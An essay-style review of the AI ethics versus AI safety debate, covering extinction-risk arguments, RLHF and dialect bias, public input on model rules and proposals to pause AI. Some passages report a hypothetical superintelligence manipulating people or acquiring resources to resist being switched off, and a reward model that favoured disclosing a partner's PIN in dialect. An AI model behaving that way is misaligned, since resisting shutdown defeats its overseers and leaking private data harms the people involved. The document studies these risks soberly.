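Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and contend that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigners worried about catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

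### Evidence on funding and policy

Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. Critics say that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues found these claims largely unsupported. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding.

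They concede that some trade-offs are likely, since removing bias from training data might do little to prevent extinction. Their evidence has limits. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. Their policy examples also stop in 2024. The governors of California and New York signed laws on advanced AI in 2025, and Silva and Oduro cite both as signs that policy has moved towards catastrophic risk. But a state can pass such a law and still enforce its laws against discrimination.

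A better test would follow particular funders and agencies over several years to see whether they cut work on present harms when they took up catastrophic risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding among the questions their study leaves open. It is reasonable to suspect that catastrophic risk has drawn money or regulatory effort away from present harms, but there isn't much evidence for or against this.

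### The expected-harm reply

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument uses expected harm, which is the severity of an outcome multiplied by its probability. The benefit of trying to prevent the outcome is its severity multiplied by how much the effort reduces its probability.

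Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and a research programme would lower this to 0.99%. The programme would save 800,000 lives on average. A rival programme that protected 100,000 people from wrongly losing welfare payments would look small beside it. But if the research lowered the probability by only a thousandth as much, it would save 800 lives on average, and many people would prefer the welfare programme. Nobody can measure such a reduction well enough to rule out either figure.

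Some advocates of AI safety skip this step. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that other issues "cease to even matter" once we are extinct. This is true of any cause of extinction, however improbable, so it is no reason to fund work on one cause over another. Silva and Oduro object that whoever defines catastrophe decides whose suffering counts, and that harm to one group never qualifies as existential. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats extinction as the only harm worth preventing, but it does not make extinction less important, since members of every group would die.

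The safety side has a better argument about timing. A government can sometimes reverse a wrongful decision or compensate the victim, even if Hoffmann is right that money does not repair every injury. Nobody could do either after extinction, and Swoboda and colleagues note that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence. Sceptics answer that people could intervene at several points, for example by refusing to build it, keeping it away from weapons or switching it off. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that anyone could rely on opportunities that come after it is built, because it might manipulate people or acquire resources without their help. If they are right, prevention cannot wait until society has dealt with present harms.

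Hoffmann's critique makes it harder to rank present harms first on these terms. If technical repairs leave hierarchies in place, money spent on those repairs achieves less than their supporters expect, which makes present harms less tractable. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint from engineers, the "scoping argument", that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to a model.

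A structural critic can answer that the money should go to appeals offices or legal aid, where a funder can see the results within a few years. Nobody can check in the same way whether a research programme has prevented extinction. Hoffmann's work is therefore more relevant to how to spend money on present harms than to what share of funding they should get.

### Attempts to join present and future harms

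Some researchers deny that present harm and existential risk are separate problems. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposed ways existing kinds of AI could affect other known threats to humanity, without any system reaching human-level intelligence. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's broader theory, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken political and economic institutions until a further shock causes irreversible collapse.

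If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who works on surveillance or manipulation may also be reducing existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest building on her theory to place algorithmic bias and future loss of control on one continuum of unequal power and lost human agency. This would bring AI ethics and AI safety closer to Hoffmann's concern with institutions.

The theory needs evidence that particular harms add up, because societies also absorb shocks and repair their institutions. It also changes the reason for acting on present harms. A degrading search result would matter as an existential risk only if it helped cause collapse, whereas Hoffmann considers the insult wrong in itself. Someone who ranked harms by their contribution to collapse could neglect many of the injuries she writes about.

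Few researchers work across the two fields. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. But they categorized authors by counting keywords, and this method classified 51% of those with at least two papers as mixed, so the fields may overlap more than the 83.1% figure suggests.

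Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined that field's concerns with its own. The model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 set the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to bridge them and 32 attacked the other field's framing. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack, but only 1.5% of them did so. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, but they changed some of their scores after reading the model's reasons, so their final agreement with the model is not fully independent. Even allowing for some scoring errors, open hostility is rare in the research literature, and most papers take no position on which harms should come first.

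The bridging papers often address whose values an AI system should follow. None of the 59 addresses resistance to adversarial attacks, which a fifth of the disengaged papers cover. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see room for more joint work on independent audits and incident reporting, which could expose both discriminatory and dangerous systems. A government can support such measures without deciding which harm is worse. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately set aside cases in which the two fields' goals exclude each other. An agency that can fund an appeals service or research on deceptive AI, but not both, still has to compare the harms' severity, probability and tractability.

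## What the critique implies for technical alignment

Hoffmann is not known to have written about training language models on human preferences, and no one else is known to have applied her account of fairness to it. Extending her critique to technical alignment is therefore mostly inference, though it has some support from alignment researchers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls fairness and bias in machine learning "fundamentally alignment problems", since it counts an AI as misaligned whenever its reward function differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) comes closer to Hoffmann's conclusion, arguing that the standard training method "treats a political problem as a technical one" because people's legitimate claims conflict and averaging their ratings hides the conflict.

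### How a model learns from preferences

That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as the foundational technique of current alignment work, in use at all the leading labs. A company starts with a model that has learned to predict text, mostly from the web, and usually fine-tunes it on example replies. Raters then compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices, engineers fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score r so that

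P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores predict an even split among raters, and a larger gap predicts a more lopsided split. Finally, the company trains the system to produce high-scoring replies and penalizes it for drifting too far from the model it started with.

Suppose 100 raters compare two replies. Ninety prefer A, and the ten who prefer B are the only raters who speak a particular dialect. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores A higher than B by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If engineers give the two groups equal weight, each reply gets half the weighted votes and the gap in scores falls to zero.

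The last stage of training can turn a majority into near unanimity. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is to multiply the system's starting odds of producing A over B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With even starting odds and β = 1, the system would produce A nine times out of ten, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, a setting used in experiments discussed below, the odds would be about 3.5 billion to one, and the dialect speakers would practically never see the reply they prefer. Real training need not reach this optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction. Equal weighting prevents this shift by making r_A − r_B zero, but it also leaves the starting odds unchanged. If the original model favoured A because most web text does, the system will continue to favour it.

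Weighting the groups equally needs a defence too, since each dialect speaker now counts nine times as much as any other rater. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) uses impossibility results from voting theory to show that, under fairly broad assumptions, no unique voting rule can align a system democratically. Counting every rater equally is no safer as a default, since *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that it may be an epistemic injustice, meaning a wrong done to people as sources of knowledge.

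Another option is to train on each preference group's choices separately instead of averaging them. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) reports that, in a controlled test without noise, this raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But a company that did this for dialects might have to record which dialect each user speaks, and the history of data violence that Hoffmann describes gives reasons to be wary of such records.

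None of these methods changes who chose the prompts, who recruited the raters or what the company will use the system for. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a system trained on the pooled ratings of unrepresentative contractors optimises a hidden rule for combining preferences rather than what society wants. A representative pool would correct that fault, but its members would still be choosing between two responses and could not answer that the system should not be handling the request at all.

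### Hoffmann's three limits in this process

Hoffmann's objection to looking for isolated culprits fits the example well, because no rater did anything wrong. An engineer could blame how raters were recruited, fix that, and still miss problems elsewhere. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) collects evidence that data filters disproportionately remove African American English from training text, so that it makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets, and that detectors of harmful content flag the dialect too often. However, engineers can repair filters and detectors too, so a long list of faulty parts means more work but doesn't prove that repair is futile.

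The example treats the ten dialect speakers as a group with a single preference, so her objection to taking categories as given applies to it. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that models treat formal Nigerian English differently from vernacular Nigerian speech. The models favoured the formal variety most when assessing tenants and penalised it most when assessing neighbours and roommates. An audit that used a single category for "Nigerian English" would hide these differences by averaging them.

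Hoffmann also says that a focus on disadvantage hides advantage. A fairness experiment by Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, illustrates this. They trained a model to give a tweet the same score in African American English as in standard American English, using its existing score for the standard version as the correct answer. They say they chose those scores because they were less negative, not to make standard English the norm. This is a sensible way to remove a penalty, but it leaves the model's treatment of standard English as the benchmark.

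The remaining limit is that a reward score counts only some goods. It usually stands for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reply can have both while correcting the way someone speaks. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model used the dialect. A company could add respect for dialect to its scoring criteria, but a score could not give those users authority over the criteria. Iris Marion Young thought distributive theories missed this kind of good.

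### What alignment training does to existing bias

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Valentin Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that training can hide a bias without removing it. The team gave twelve models tweets in African American English and in standard English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. In hypothetical trials where a text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When choosing between death and life imprisonment for first-degree murder, they chose death in 27.7% of cases for users of African American English and 22.8% for users of standard English.

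To study human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with such feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favorability of the adjectives that the models linked to African Americans by name rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For adjectives linked to the dialect, it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. They conclude that feedback training can widen the discrepancy between open and hidden stereotypes. That is accurate, but the gap widened because the open stereotypes improved, while the hidden ones did not get significantly worse. The two models may also differ in ways other than feedback training.

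*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models and found that their agreement with the preferred answers fell by four percentage points on average when prompts and replies were translated by rule into African American English. The drop was significant for 12 of the models. Some errors affected safety. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one reward model favoured a refusal, but it favoured the reply that gave out the PIN when the prompt and replies were in the dialect.

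Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 models scored standard English higher than the machine-translated dialect. This result is less certain than the drop in accuracy, because on pairs written by people, nine models scored the African American English version significantly higher, six scored the standard version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The rule-based translations may have sounded unnatural, but the test on human-written pairs also had a weakness, because it didn't include a prompt.

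The order of training stages can also matter. Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, had models continue sentences such as "Alex came out as genderfluid" and measured how often the text portrayed the person negatively. They trained the models with direct preference optimization (β = 0.1), which uses raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. The table gives the gap in negative portrayals, in percentage points, between gender-diverse people and people described as men or women.

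| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on examples | Preference training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Preference training alone clearly narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, hardly changed it in the smaller Llama and widened it in the larger one. Combining it with fine-tuning widened the gap in three of the four models. Ovalle and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the replies raters chose without showing it the ones they rejected, but they did not test this. Their measure may also count a sympathetic account of discrimination as negative, since one of their examples is a character who fears being fired. Even so, the standard tests would have missed the pattern, because bias tests for the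 15 leading families of preference-trained models they surveyed routinely covered men and women but rarely anyone else.

Kondapally and colleagues found that newer training had not solved the dialect problem. They had three models rate paired tweets on 12 traits, including intelligence and rudeness. The bias generally grew when a model rated both versions side by side, as it might when ranking job applicants. DeepSeek-V3's average effect size rose by 52%. After the fairness training, the gap in side-by-side ratings narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. The training targets came from tweets scored separately, so training on comparisons might work better.

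*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports more success with a technical fix. All six models tested were more likely to continue African American English in standard English than in the same dialect. The researchers compared each model's internal activity on the two dialects and averaged the differences to find a direction that represented dialect. They added that direction at the four layers that most affected this tendency. This shifted the models towards matching the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative did, with little loss of fluency in standard English.

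Structural critics would have more reason to cite *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. It finds hidden dialect bias in ten models from Western, East Asian, Middle Eastern and European developers, and attributes the bias to web text they all learn from. If that is right, a buyer cannot avoid the bias by changing supplier. But the success of dialect steering suggests that some of the bias can be repaired technically, even if it has a shared source. Most of the models named in these studies were well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to how large the bias is in those systems.

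### Public input and the final say

If the problem is who decides a model's rules, companies could ask the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. It later added one principle informed by the exercise, on accessibility for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. Participants had some influence on a product, but Anthropic decided how to turn their votes into training rules and which of those rules to keep.

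OpenAI did something similar for its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the document, and adopted changes based on the disagreements. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), participants came from more than 50 countries and agreement was 80%. High agreement may mean that OpenAI had judged public opinion well, but the result covers only the questions OpenAI asked.

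Both exercises fit Hoffmann's account of inclusion in one respect, because the companies asked participants how a model should behave but kept the decision about whether to build it. Hoffmann writes that inclusion leaves people a choice between accepting the system's terms or withdrawing, and a survey participant who objected to the whole project would have been in much the same position. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that mechanisms like collective alignment "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. This overstates the control that the survey gives people, since the company may decline to follow the results.

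These projects do not support Hoffmann's stronger claim, that inclusion weakens resistance, because neither measured whether taking part made people less willing to oppose the company. Participation also had some effect, so it was not purely symbolic. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* recommends requiring developers to disclose their voting rules. Outsiders could then see whose preferences a company had overridden, but they would need a further power, such as a binding vote or a right of appeal, to reverse the decision.

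### Why communities need systems they can steer

Alignment researchers have a good reply to the structural critique. A community could win complete authority over an AI system and still gain little if the system did not do what the community decided. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* lists getting a system to accept shutdown or changes to its goals as an alignment problem. A community can exercise a right to switch off a harmful system only if someone has solved that problem, at least when the system is capable enough to resist.

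Hoffmann has endorsed part of this herself. *Manifest-No*, the feminist declaration on data that she co-wrote with Cifor, Garcia and colleagues, commits to making data systems "intelligible, tangible, and controllable" for the people whose lives they affect. Interpretability research could help make these systems intelligible, and alignment could help make them controllable. The two concerns can coincide, as they did in the reward model that gave out the PIN, where the failure to recognise a dialect was also a failure of control.

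But control over a system benefits whoever has it. A landlord could use a perfectly obedient system to screen out tenants more efficiently, and aligning it better with the landlord's wishes would make this worse. A community that wants to use a powerful system therefore needs it to be aligned, but alignment alone does not put the community in charge. Someone who thinks nobody should build the system needs only an effective ban, not alignment.

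Current methods may not provide enough control. *Alignment as Institutional Design* argues that human feedback becomes less reliable as systems act more independently, because people check a smaller share of their actions. If so, even a company that gave the public a real vote could not promise to carry out the result.

### Refusal and the power to say no

The *Manifest-No* grew out of a workshop in August 2019. In it, Cifor and colleagues make 32 refusals, each paired with a commitment. They want "no" to be a real option in every online interaction with data-driven products, and they recognise that some people cannot opt out safely. They also refuse to let privileged people decide for others, or to let technology companies keep postponing vulnerable users' needs until the next round of funding, testing or patching.

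In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Like the *Manifest-No*, the sponsors treat not building something as a legitimate choice. They would give that choice to Congress, which could bind every American company. The bill would not give a welfare claimant a new right to refuse an ordinary scoring system, because it targets much more capable AI.

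Anthropic's refusal was smaller and voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. In response, the AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

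The delay shows that a leading company can say "not yet", which Hoffmann found almost nobody saying in 2020. But the company remains free to go ahead in January, and OpenAI's abandoned pledge to step aside for a safer project suggests that outsiders cannot rely much on such promises. Silva and Oduro found that most developers' safety policies would not require them to stop over racial discrimination. People harmed by such discrimination would have to persuade a company to treat it as a reason to stop, or persuade a legislature to make the company stop.

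The *Manifest-No* would move that power to the affected communities, but it does not explain what should happen when their members disagree. Some speakers of African American English might welcome a model that answers in their dialect, while others might refuse to let a company collect the tweets needed to build it. The company can meet the first group's wishes only by using data that the second group wants to withhold. Letting individuals opt out would protect their own tweets but would not stop the product, and a collective veto would need rules about who may cast it.
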